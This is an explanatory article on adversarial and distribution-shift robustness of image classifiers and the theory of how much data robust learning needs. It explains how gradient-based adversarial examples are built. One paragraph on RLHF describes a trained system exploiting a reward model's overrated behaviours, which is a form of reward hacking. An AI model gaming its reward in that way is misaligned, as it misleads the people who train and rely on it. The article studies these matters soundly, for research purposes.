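# Does More and More Varied Training Data Give Machines Human-Like Robustness?

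## Two kinds of robustness, and three senses of "human-like"

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that give a picture one label, such as "toucan" or "school bus", from a fixed list. Researchers usually compare these classifiers with people. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) opens by observing that small changes to an image do not fool human vision, and that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse it much, whereas the classifiers of the time had trouble with both kinds of change.

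An obvious remedy is more training data, or more varied data, since by adulthood a person has seen a great many things in many kinds of light. Whether the remedy works depends on which kind of robustness is meant. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers use the word for several different things, and data need not affect them all in the same way.

### The classifier and its test error

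To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (a common input size) is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, with one number for each pixel's red, green and blue values. A classifier f is a function that assigns a label to each such list. Its builders start with a function that has millions of adjustable parameters, run it on labelled photographs, and nudge the parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse.

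The photographs come from somewhere: particular websites, cameras, countries, decades. Statisticians treat that source as a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y its correct label. This is the training distribution. The test error is the chance of a mistake on a fresh draw from it,

P[ f(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Researchers estimate the test error by holding some photographs back from training and counting the model's mistakes on them. Standard accuracy is one minus the test error. Both measure performance only on D, so a model that scores very well on D may do badly on images from elsewhere.

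A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that arises in unmodified real images, such as pictures by new photographers, pictures from another country, or a picture of a chair lying on its side. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use the same criterion of unmodified images in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One of their examples is ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers collected to reproduce the one in ImageNet, the field's standard collection of labelled photographs.

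A synthetic distortion, by contrast, alters existing images by a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on the model being tested. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark called ImageNet-C from fifteen such distortions, each at five strengths. They include low-light camera noise, blur from camera motion, computer-generated fog, and JPEG compression artefacts.

To find a worst-case input, which most papers call an adversarial example, an attacker takes a photograph that a particular model classifies correctly, fixes a set of allowed changes, and searches within that set for a version the model gets wrong. This search takes little computation if the attacker has access to the model's parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*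 (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed moving every value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss, all in one step. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and pull the image back whenever it leaves the allowed set.

Taori and colleagues class worst-case inputs as synthetic shifts, since the search for them modifies pixels. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it groups these inputs with corruptions such as simulated fog, and data may affect robustness to the two quite differently. Simulated fog is generated the same way whatever classifier is tested, while a worst-case input is defined relative to a particular model.

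### Average error and worst-case error

For a natural shift or a synthetic distortion, the quantity of interest is an average. Call the new distribution Q:

average error on Q = P[ f(x) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn from Q.

(Models that do better on the standard test tend to do better on shifted data too, so Taori and colleagues also compute effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what standard accuracy would predict.)

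For worst-case inputs the definition has an extra clause. In the form that Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, give it,

robust error = P[ there is an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Here B(x) is the set of permitted versions of x. Usually it contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. Nobody can check all of B(x) for a large network, so researchers report the share of images the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

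Robust error counts a photograph as a failure if there is even one version of it in B(x) that the classifier gets wrong, so it can be far higher than the average error over those versions. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a photograph may go up by one step of the usual 256-level scale, go down by one, or stay the same. The photograph then has 3^150,528 possible versions, a number with more than 71,000 digits. If the classifier errs on one in a billion versions of every photograph in the test set, its average error on random alterations is one in a billion, but its robust error is 100 per cent, because every photograph has a misclassified version in its B(x). Schmidt and colleagues make the same observation in terms of probability, noting that adversarial examples are compatible with a low test error as long as they take up only a small share of the distribution.

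A low robust error does guarantee a low average error under any random distortion that stays inside B(x). But the guarantee doesn't cover thick fog or a new camera angle, which change many pixel values by much more than the usual limits allow.

### Why the worst change is so much worse than a random one

The counting argument shows that failures could lie close to every image, but it gives no reason to think they do. To find one, it helps to look at the simplest classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues did.

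A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results into a score, and outputs "cat" if the score is above some threshold and "dog" if it is below. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and the image has d = 150,528 pixel values. If a separate fair coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, each toss moves the score by +ε or −ε, and most of these moves cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation ε√d, so a typical random change moves the score by about 388ε.

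To lower the score, an attacker subtracts ε wherever the weight is +1 and adds ε wherever it is −1. Every change lowers the score by ε, so the total drop is εd, or 150,528ε. A random change of the same size at every pixel has a smaller effect, by a factor of √d, or about 388.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that one step of the 256-level scale is 1/255, and a photograph scores 100 above the threshold. Random one-step changes typically move the score by about 1.5, so a fall of 100 would be some 66 standard deviations out and practically never happens. The attacker can cause that fall by moving 25,500 well-chosen values, about a sixth of the total, by one step each, a change no one looking at the picture would notice.

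The gap widens with the number of inputs. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that to change a linear classifier's label, noise in a random direction must with high probability be on the order of √d times as long as the shortest change that would do so, where d is the number of inputs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, related the same distances to error rates. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a small image produces noisy copies at a distance of about 5.54 from the original. If a linear classifier gets a fraction μ of these copies wrong, its nearest mistake lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For μ = 1 per cent, this distance is 0.23, more than twenty times closer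 than the noisy copies.

Real networks are not linear, so this may not fully carry over to them. Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to curved boundaries between classes, but only if the curvature is small enough, which has to be measured for each network. The ratio of 388 also assumes weights of equal size, the extreme case for a per-pixel budget. The ratio is lower if a few pixels carry most of the weight.

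The arithmetic also doesn't make failure inevitable. If the typical cat scores more than εd above the threshold, no permitted change can get it classified as a dog. When ε is one step, this requires a margin of about 590 instead of 100. Whether training produces weights with such margins depends on the examples and on what the training procedure rewards.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the examples as they are, and nothing in that objective mentions their neighbours. Adversarial training puts the neighbours in. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

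choose parameters θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in B(x) of loss(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the procedure alternates between them. For each batch of photographs, it runs several gradient steps on each photograph's pixels to raise the loss while keeping the changes within the budget, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered versions. It has to compute new attacks for the next batch because the model has changed. Mathematical work as recent as *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) still starts from this formulation.

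Adding random noise to the training images takes less computation, but it is a poor substitute. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that random changes mostly cancel, as in the linear example, so a noisy copy is seldom much harder than the original.

If training drives the inner maximum close to zero, no permitted change can fool the model on those examples. This guarantee covers only changes within B(x). Researchers keep budgets small partly so that the correct label stays the same, but a real attacker may not care about keeping changes small. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of malicious software, which only has to get past the detector and doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless program.

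AI safety researchers care about worst-case error because some training methods in effect search for it. Developers may train one network, called a reward model, to score outcomes as people would, and then train a second system to obtain high scores. This optimisation favours any behaviour that the reward model overrates, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to finding adversarial examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons that people supplied and still be badly wrong about the behaviour that the second system ends up learning.

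### What "human-like" could mean

In the loosest sense, a model is "human-like" if it is as accurate as people on the same images. For example, it might get as many foggy photographs right as people do. That result applies only to the images tested, so the model may still be much less accurate than people on sketches.

A person and a model with equal accuracy can also fail on different images. Suppose each labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both fail on about 10 images. If the actual overlap were 90, they would probably find the same things hard, but it could also be zero. Failing on the same images is therefore a stricter sense of "human-like". Researchers measure it with error consistency, the overlap in failures beyond what the two accuracies alone would produce. This matters in practice because people learn over a lifetime where other people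 tend to make mistakes, and that experience is of little use with a machine that makes different ones.

"Human-like" can also mean as resistant to optimised inputs as people are, but this is hard to compare fairly. An attacker can compute a network's gradients and try a million variations overnight, but can't do either to a person, so people may seem more resistant than they are. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the possibility that people have adversarial examples too, and that these are just harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is still a black box.

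Hendrycks and colleagues argue that matching human robustness is not enough for rare and extreme events. They mention the 2008 financial crisis as one that groups of people handled badly.

### More data and more diverse data

More data, strictly speaking, means more examples drawn from the same distribution D, while more diverse data means examples drawn from a broader distribution. If D covers photographs of dogs in Californian gardens, another million of these would be more data, and ten thousand images that include dogs in snow, dogs at night and charcoal drawings of dogs would be more diverse data.

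More samples from the training distribution D give a better estimate of what it contains, but they cannot include anything D never produces. A broader distribution can, and it also changes what counts as a shift. A charcoal sketch is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, for a model trained only on photographs, but not for one whose training images included sketches. A model can therefore improve on a "shifted" test because its training data now covers that kind of test, without getting better at handling shifts.

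The distinction between size and variety is less clear in a real collection, because a bigger sample tends to include more rare cases. If one photograph in 100,000 shows a stop sign under snow, a sample of 10,000 will most likely contain none, and a sample of ten million will contain about a hundred. Bigger collections also tend to draw on more of the internet. *Generalized but not Robust* (2022) describes the link between size and variety as an often unexamined assumption, and warns that a large collection is not necessarily diverse.

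Experimenters can separate the effects of the amount of training data from those of its variety. They can train on random fractions of a single collection, so that size changes while the source stays the same, or they can fix the total number of images and vary the make-up. For instance, a set of 60,000 images could contain 600 pictures in each of 100 categories or 60 in each of 1,000.

The altered images in adversarial training depend on the model's current state, so no one could collect them in advance as part of a broader distribution. They are also not further draws from D. Training still needs an outside supply of original labelled photographs to alter. The sample complexity is the number of photographs needed to reach a given error, and a number that is more than enough for a low test error may be far too small for a low robust error.

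## Theory: why robust learning can need more examples

Until 2018, most researchers working on defending classifiers assumed that a training set big enough for low test error was also big enough for low robust error. Schmidt and colleagues tested this assumption mathematically. Because nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, they used two artificial distributions simple enough to calculate how many examples are needed for low error of each kind. In one of them, low robust error requires more examples than low test error, by a factor that grows with the size of the image.

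### Two clouds of points

In the Gaussian model, each input is a list of d numbers, which can stand for pixel values, and belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. A hidden pattern θ*, also a list of d numbers, separates the classes. The model generates each example by choosing the label y with a fair coin toss, then adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in yθ*. The examples form two round clouds, one around θ* and the other around −θ*.

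The pattern has length √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The noise is much larger. Its standard deviation σ is a constant times d^(1/4), and d^(1/4) is about 20 for a photograph with 150,528 values. A single pixel therefore gives almost no information about the class, and a classifier must combine evidence from many pixels.

The learning method is simple. It multiplies each training example by its label, which flips the negative examples so that both clouds are centred on θ*, and averages the results into a list of weights w. A linear classifier with these weights then labels a new input x by the sign of its score, w·x. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if the constant in σ is small enough, a single training example gives this method a standard error of at most 1 per cent, with high probability.

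For robust error, they let an attacker move every number by up to ε and proved a bound in each direction. The upper bound covers budgets up to 1/4. The averaging method reaches a robust error of 1 per cent once the number of examples n satisfies

n ≥ c₂ε²√d,

where c₂ is a constant. (For budgets below d^(−1/4)/4, a single example is still enough.) The lower bound covers every possible learning algorithm, including adversarial training of a network of any size with unlimited computing power. If

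n ≤ c₃ε²√d / log d,

with another constant c₃, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is practically one half. A program that answers +1 to everything also has a robust error of one half, since it is right about half the inputs and no attack can change its answer. Below the threshold, then, no algorithm can do noticeably better than a program that ignores its input.

### Where the √d comes from

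The upper bound follows from the same kind of arithmetic as the linear classifier in the previous section. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each coordinate from σ to σ/√n, so the weights are

w = θ* + (σ/√n)g,

where g is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Now take a new input from the positive class. The true pattern contributes θ*·θ* = d to its score, and this is the signal.

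Without an attacker, the errors in the weights do little harm because some push the score up, others push it down, and they mostly cancel. The largest random term comes from the noise in the weights multiplying the noise in the new input, with a standard deviation of about σ²√d/√n. With one example and σ = c·d^(1/4), this standard deviation is about c²d. If c is small enough, the signal d is several standard deviations above zero, and one example is enough.

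An attacker stops the cancelling and lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A Gaussian number has an average absolute value of about 0.8 standard deviations, so while the noise in the weights is well above 1, the drop is about

0.8 · ε · d · σ/√n.

The signal d is larger than this drop only if n > 0.64ε²σ². Putting in σ = c·d^(1/4) gives a requirement of order ε²√d.

For example, if d = 150,528, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, σ = 12 and ε = 1/4, one training example gives a standard classification error of about 0.4 per cent. However, the attack lowers the score by 2.4 times the signal, so it succeeds on practically every input. With six examples, the reduction is about equal to the signal, and with twelve, the robust error falls below 1 per cent.

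### Why a cleverer method does not escape

The lower bound needs a different argument because it must hold for every possible learning method. Schmidt and colleagues assume that each entry of θ* is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. Given the training set, the best estimate of θ*, written μ, is the training average multiplied by n/(σ² + n), which shrinks it towards zero. Anyone who has seen only the training set must expect new positive examples to scatter around μ and new negative ones around −μ, with the same spread.

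The attacker subtracts μ from every positive input and adds μ to every negative one. Both classes are now centered at zero and look the same, so for someone who knows only the training set, the altered inputs contain no information about their labels.

This attack is within the budget if no entry of μ is larger than ε. With few examples, a typical entry of μ has size about √n/σ, and the largest of d such entries is roughly √(2 log d) times that, so the attack works while n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d). The published theorem has an 8 in place of the 2, and setting σ to c·d^(1/4) in it gives the bound above.

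The same change works on every input of a class and against every algorithm. Adversarial examples made for one network were already known to often fool others, and this very simple model has that property too. The attacker could also leave individual inputs alone and move the centre of each cloud by up to ε per coordinate. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their lower bound therefore also covers some distribution shifts, though only worst-case ones. A new camera or a new country also changes photographs, but those changes have no particular reason to cancel what the training set revealed.

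An algorithm that starts with some knowledge of θ* could also need fewer examples than the bound requires, because the proof assumes that all patterns are possible and that the algorithm learns about the true one only from the training examples. Schmidt and colleagues mention that the architecture of image networks already includes some prior information about images, and suggest that adding more could help.

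### From the formula to photographs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32. In the Gaussian model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of values, so the larger images need seven times as many. A single example is still enough for low error on unperturbed inputs at either size.

We can't use the formula to work out a number of photographs, because the main theorems leave their constants unspecified. The constants matter a lot, because in the example above √d is 388, yet twelve examples were enough. The appendix gives explicit values, but only for the Gaussian model, and nobody knows what σ would be for pictures of cats and dogs. With the appendix's values, the lower bound in the case above is about a tenth of one training example, so it doesn't rule out learning from a single example. With the same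 ratio of noise to d^(1/4), the bound would rule that out only for inputs with tens of millions of values.

The factor of seven also assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent and that σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4). But neighbouring pixels in an enlarged photograph are nearly copies of each other. So the theorem is better evidence for a mechanism, in which small errors in the weights cancel on ordinary inputs and add up under attack, than for any particular rate.

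### Nearly black-and-white images

By 2018, adversarial training worked well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the most robust networks stayed around 90 per cent accurate under fairly large changes to the images. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that this was because most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or fully white. In their second distribution, the Bernoulli model, every pixel is fully one or the other.

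Every pixel is now either +1 or −1, and so is every entry of the pattern θ*. In an example of the positive class, each pixel matches θ* with probability 1/2 + τ. In the negative class, each pixel matches −θ* with the same probability. The bias τ is of order d^(−1/4), so one example is again enough to reach a standard error of 1 per cent.

Suppose there are 150,528 pixels and each matches its class pattern 55 per cent of the time. If the weights come from one training example, a new input scores 1,505 on average, with a standard deviation of about 388, so mistakes are rare. But every weight is +1 or −1, so an attack that changes each pixel by ε lowers the score by 150,528ε, as in the previous section. Changes of 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, are enough to wipe out the average score. With unlimited examples, the weights would match the pattern exactly, and the classifier could withstand changes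 of nearly 0.1.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that every method for learning a linear classifier has this problem. For budgets comparable to τ, these methods again need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. For budgets above 3τ, a linear classifier's robust error is at least one sixth, no matter how many examples it learns from.

The remedy is to round each pixel to +1 or −1 before applying the weights. Any change smaller than 1 leaves the pixel's sign as it was, so rounding restores the original image exactly. A single training example then gives a robust error of at most 1 per cent for every ε below 1. Two distributions can thus be equally easy to learn in the ordinary sense but differ greatly in how many extra examples robustness requires, and for one of them a classifier with a suitable built-in operation can need no extra examples.

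### Experiments on digits and small photographs

Schmidt and colleagues looked for a similar gap in real images by training networks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. SVHN has more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. They drew random subsets of increasing size from each dataset, each containing the smaller ones, and attacked the trained networks with twenty gradient steps. For each subset size and attack budget, they kept the best result across all the training budgets and network sizes tried, because they wanted to learn about the data rather than one particular model.

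On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took many more images with an attacker than without one. SVHN was large enough to show where more images stop helping, and standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy reached its maximum.

Rounding also helped in practice. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters, the network needed far fewer images to become robust. The original network could have learned such filters, so fixing them only reduced its capacity. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference. These results are probably the paper's best support for its theory, since the Bernoulli model predicts the success on MNIST and gives no reason to expect one on CIFAR-10.

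A result from a larger network on CIFAR-10 had prompted the study. After adversarial training, this network correctly classified essentially all 50,000 training photographs even under attack. On new photographs, its standard accuracy was about 87 per cent, but its robust accuracy was only 47 per cent, the best published figure at the time. So the network was large enough to be robust around its training photographs, but that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

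Schmidt and colleagues read this as a sign that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly. A gap between training and test accuracy would also appear if the training procedure found a poor solution among the many that fit the training set. Training on random subsets shows what happens with fewer images than CIFAR-10 contains, so any claim that more images would help is an extrapolation. The experiments also varied n and ε but never d on its own, so they don't test the square-root law.

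### How much the gap depends on the data

*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation of the √d result and concludes more generally that training a robust model takes a lot of data. Many papers support similar conclusions. But Xiong and colleagues, who reviewed 77 of them, warn that most of the formal results use simple artificial distributions with assumptions that real datasets don't meet. Other theorems show that the results depend heavily on those assumptions.

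The two classes in the Gaussian model overlap, which is questionable because a photograph of a cat is seldom also a photograph of a dog. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies classes with a gap between them. It first assumes a gap just wide enough for some linear classifier to withstand every change of size r. For every learning algorithm there is then a distribution on which its expected robust error is at least of order d/n, while a standard method achieves an ordinary error of order 1/n. Robust learning can therefore need on the order of d times as many examples to reach the same error, a larger factor than in the Gaussian model. This is because a robust boundary has to run through a narrow corridor between the classes, and only examples close to the edge show where the corridor is.

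If the corridor is wider than it needs to be, with some extra room γ on top of r, Bhattacharjee and colleagues have an algorithm whose robust error is of order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data. The dimension no longer appears in the formula, so high-dimensional inputs don't by themselves make robust learning need more examples. The results are for linear classifiers, with an extension to kernel methods (linear classifiers applied to transformed inputs). No linear rule on raw pixels reliably tells cats from dogs, so the results don't settle which case photographs belong to.

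A newer theorem seems at first to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. They measure difficulty by the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, the largest number of inputs that members of the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on d numbers, it is d + 1. If the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, a learner can reach a target robust error with a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by that error, plus a term for the desired confidence. This holds whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make. The best earlier bound could be exponential in the VC dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns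 VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reached the same rate independently and slightly earlier.

Both kinds of theorem can be true because they compare different things. A worst-case guarantee has to cover the hardest distributions, and on those even ordinary learning of a linear classifier takes on the order of d examples. The two-cloud distribution is an easy one, for which ordinary learning takes one example and robust learning about √d. Both numbers are below the worst-case figure, so the gap between them doesn't show up in a worst-case theorem. Photographs are probably closer to the easy case, since networks with more parameters than training images still reach a low test error. The comparison by Schmidt and colleagues is therefore likely more relevant to image classifiers, although the distribution they use is far from realistic.

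The need for extra examples also depends on requiring the answer to stay correct under every permitted change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, constructs a learning problem in which withstanding every permitted change can take far more examples than ordinary learning, but withstanding all but a small fraction of them takes no more, however small the fraction. Tests with random noise or simulated fog likewise measure average rather than worst-case performance, so a theorem about the worst case is no reason to think that robustness to noise or fog requires a larger training set.

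### Whether enough data would be enough

The lower bound shows that robust learning requires more data in one theoretical model. It does not show that more data would be enough, which is what someone deciding whether to collect another hundred million photographs needs to know. According to later work, not all of the data need labels.

In the Gaussian model, the averaging method becomes robust once the training set is large enough, even though it takes no account of attackers and is trained only on unaltered inputs. But this result depends on the model's particular settings. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) studied two Gaussian clouds without restricting the noise level, the shape of the clouds or the distance between them. They found that the averaging method does not, in general, approach the lowest achievable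 robust error, even with unlimited data.

One of their simulations shows why. Inputs have 50 coordinates with noise of standard deviation 1, and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.1. The two class means are a vector and its negative, and the vector has one large entry, for instance 1.1, followed by 49 entries of 0.1. An attacker can cancel each of those 49 weak clues, so the best robust classifier ignores them and uses only the first coordinate, which gives a robust error of 15.9 per cent. The averaging method keeps using the weak clues because they help on inputs nobody has tampered with. By the paper's formula, its robust error is 19.9 per cent in the limit of infinite data, because more examples only bring its weights closer to the wrong values. Dan and colleagues designed a different estimator that takes the attacker's limit into account, and it converges to the best robust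 error.

More training data can't always make a classifier robust. Dan and colleagues also compare two distributions that are equally easy to classify without an attacker, with a standard error below one in ten million. In one, the classes differ in a single coordinate, and a classifier can be almost as accurate under attack as without one. In the other, the difference is spread evenly over all d coordinates, so the difference in each coordinate is within the attacker's budget. The best possible robust error is then one half, whatever the training set.

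These are linear classifiers, and a neural network could in principle find better solutions. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied whether ordinary training finds them. Their data form k clusters, each with one label, whose centres lie far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions. They trained two-layer networks by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the training set is somewhat larger than the number of clusters and training reaches a small enough loss, the network classifies new examples well.

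A robust network exists for these data. To change its answer on a typical input, an attacker would have to move the input a distance of order √d, comparable to the distance between clusters. Frei and colleagues proved that gradient flow nevertheless converges to a network that a much smaller change can fool, and that the same change works across test examples. An earlier theorem by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, required fewer training examples than input dimensions, so more data might still have solved the problem. The newer proof holds for very large training sets and for networks of any width, so in this setting neither more examples nor a bigger model makes ordinary training robust.

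Adversarial training changes the objective but does not always remove the difficulty. In its idealised form, which theorists call robust empirical risk minimisation, it finds a classifier in the chosen family with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this can fail even for families with a VC dimension of 1. The 2026 theorems avoid this failure with a method that runs robust training many times on different random selections from the training set and combines the resulting classifiers by vote.

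Voting helps because each classifier may misclassify a different altered version of the same photograph. Every classifier can then have a high robust error even though most of them classify any given version correctly. The majority vote fails only if at least half of the classifiers misclassify the same version.

The number of times a method runs robust training can matter as much as the number of examples. Montasser constructed families of classifiers for which any method that runs robust training too few times has, with probability at least one third, a robust error above 20 per cent, no matter how many examples it receives. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the VC dimension, though for linear classifiers it grows only in proportion to that dimension. These constructions are designed to be hard and may have little to do with photographs. Hanneke and Shaeiri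 leave open whether voting of this kind would narrow the gap between training and test robustness in real networks.

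## Theory: where extra examples stop helping

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, and researchers commonly expected more training data to eliminate this drop. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that in two simple models more data can make the drop larger. They compared a classifier trained normally with one trained adversarially on the same n examples, and analyzed how the difference in their test loss on unaltered inputs changes as n grows.

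### Attack strength and the cost in standard accuracy

Their Gaussian model is a pair of clouds like the one in the previous section, with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The classifier is linear, with each weight between −1 and 1, and its loss on an example is the negative of the label times the score. This loss is a sum of one term per coordinate, so we can study a single coordinate on its own.

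Let u be the training average of label times input value, which estimates μ. In ordinary training, a weight w has loss −uw, so the best weight is +1 if u is positive and −1 if u is negative. Under attack the loss is −uw + ε|w|, because the attacker can always lower the score by ε|w|. A nonzero weight now lowers the loss only if u is further from zero than ε. Otherwise the best weight is 0.

When μ = 1, σ = 2 and the budget is ε = 0.5, the two methods' expected test losses differ by only 0.01 after one example, because neither method has learned much. Ordinary training then improves quickly, since it only needs u to have the right sign, while adversarial training needs u to exceed 0.5. The gap reaches about 0.11 at sixteen examples and shrinks to 0.006 at a hundred. With the same μ and σ but ε = 1.5, the gap keeps growing towards 1, because u settles near 1, which is within the budget, and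 the robust classifier's weight ends up at 0.

So whether an attack is weak or strong depends on its size relative to the signal μ. Under a weak attack the gap eventually closes, but Chen and colleagues showed that it first grows for a number of examples on the order of (σ/μ)² log[1/(1 − ε/μ)]. With μ = 1, σ = 12 and ε = 0.9, it grows until there are at least 663 examples. Their Bernoulli model behaves in much the same way, except that the gap oscillates around its trend. If pixels match their class pattern 55 per cent of the time in that model, an attack budget of 0.1 separates weak attacks from strong ones.

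In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020), the same group studied the robust classifier's own loss on unaltered inputs. They described three regimes in the Gaussian model. More data always helps under a weak attack, but it hurts under a strong one once the training set is large enough. Under a medium attack, with ε a little below μ, the loss falls, rises for a while, and then falls again as the training set grows.

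The middle regime is doubtful because the proofs in both papers use an incorrect formula for the robust weight. When u lies between −ε and ε, the formula gives a weight of full size and the wrong sign, though a weight of 0 has a lower training loss under attack. Correcting the weight halves every gap but doesn't change where it rises and falls, so the conclusion about the gap still holds. But the robust classifier's loss then falls steadily for every ε below μ, without the temporary rise. The only remaining evidence for the middle regime is a simulation that counts actual mistakes instead of using the linear loss. With μ = σ = 1 and budgets between 0.7 and 1.0, Min and colleagues saw the error rise and then fall.

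They also give a small example that counts mistakes and needs no such correction. It has ten columns, each containing two possible inputs, a positive one at height μ and a negative one at −μ. A classifier sets a boundary in each column and calls everything above it positive. If several boundaries are equally good, training picks the one closest to 0, so an untouched column has its boundary at 0, which separates the two inputs perfectly.

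If the attacker can move inputs by more than 2μ, a positive training example in a column forces adversarial training to put the boundary ε below it, at μ − ε. This is lower than −μ, so the classifier labels the negative input in that column positive. The classifier therefore gets one of the two inputs wrong in every column that has appeared in the training set. After n examples, the expected standard error is ½[1 − (9/10)ⁿ], which is 5 per cent for one example, 33 per cent for ten, and close to 50 per cent for a large training set.

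Robust error, meanwhile, falls from 100 per cent with no data towards 50 per cent, because each column that appears gains one input the attacker can't flip. More data helps with the adversarial training task, but that task conflicts with standard accuracy because the budget is larger than the distance between the two classes. Researchers normally choose budgets for images to avoid this, so the example is probably a poor guide to small pixel changes. Weak clues like those in Dan and colleagues' simulation are a more realistic worry, since a robust classifier has to give them up however many examples it is trained on.

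### The universal law of robustness

A second limit is the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy data with a smooth function takes far more parameters than fitting it without requiring smoothness. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If L is small, a small change to the input cannot change the output much.

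Suppose the labels are numbers between −1 and 1 and contain some randomness, so that even the best predictor has an average squared error ν above zero. If one label in twenty is flipped at random, for instance, ν is 0.19. Now take a model with p parameters whose squared error on the n training examples is below ν by a margin η, which means it has memorised some of the noise. As Peter (2026) restates the law in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, with high probability

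L ≥ c · η · √(nd/p),

where c is a constant and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. To keep L from growing, p has to be on the order of nd. Without the demand for smoothness, about n parameters can be enough.

The result assumes that the parameters have bounded size and that the function changes smoothly with them. It also assumes isoperimetry, a property of the input distribution under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere both have this property.

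The bound depends on d because of isoperimetry. If inputs have typical length 1, a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by only about L/√d from one input to the next. To memorise noise, the function needs these variations to correlate with the random errors in n labels. For one fixed function, the chance of that is roughly exp(−ndη²/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) distinguishable functions, up to logarithms, so one of them is likely to memorise the noise only if p is at least about ndη²/L². Solving for L gives the bound.

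For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with p = 10 million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 3.9. With a hundred times as many images, it rises to 39, and the network would need a billion parameters to return it to 3.9. Adding data without enlarging the model therefore makes a smooth fit harder.

These figures show how the bound scales, but they can't be used to decide how large a network to build. Peter's version has an explicit constant of 1/512, which makes the guaranteed value of L in this example far below 1, too low to rule anything out. The d in the formula may also overstate the difficulty of photographs, because their pixels depend heavily on one another. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary instead of d.

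The law also applies only to models that fit the noise. A network of fixed size that receives more and more examples may stop memorising wrong labels, and the bound then no longer constrains its smoothness. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work on random-feature models, which train only a network's last layer and stay fragile however large they get.

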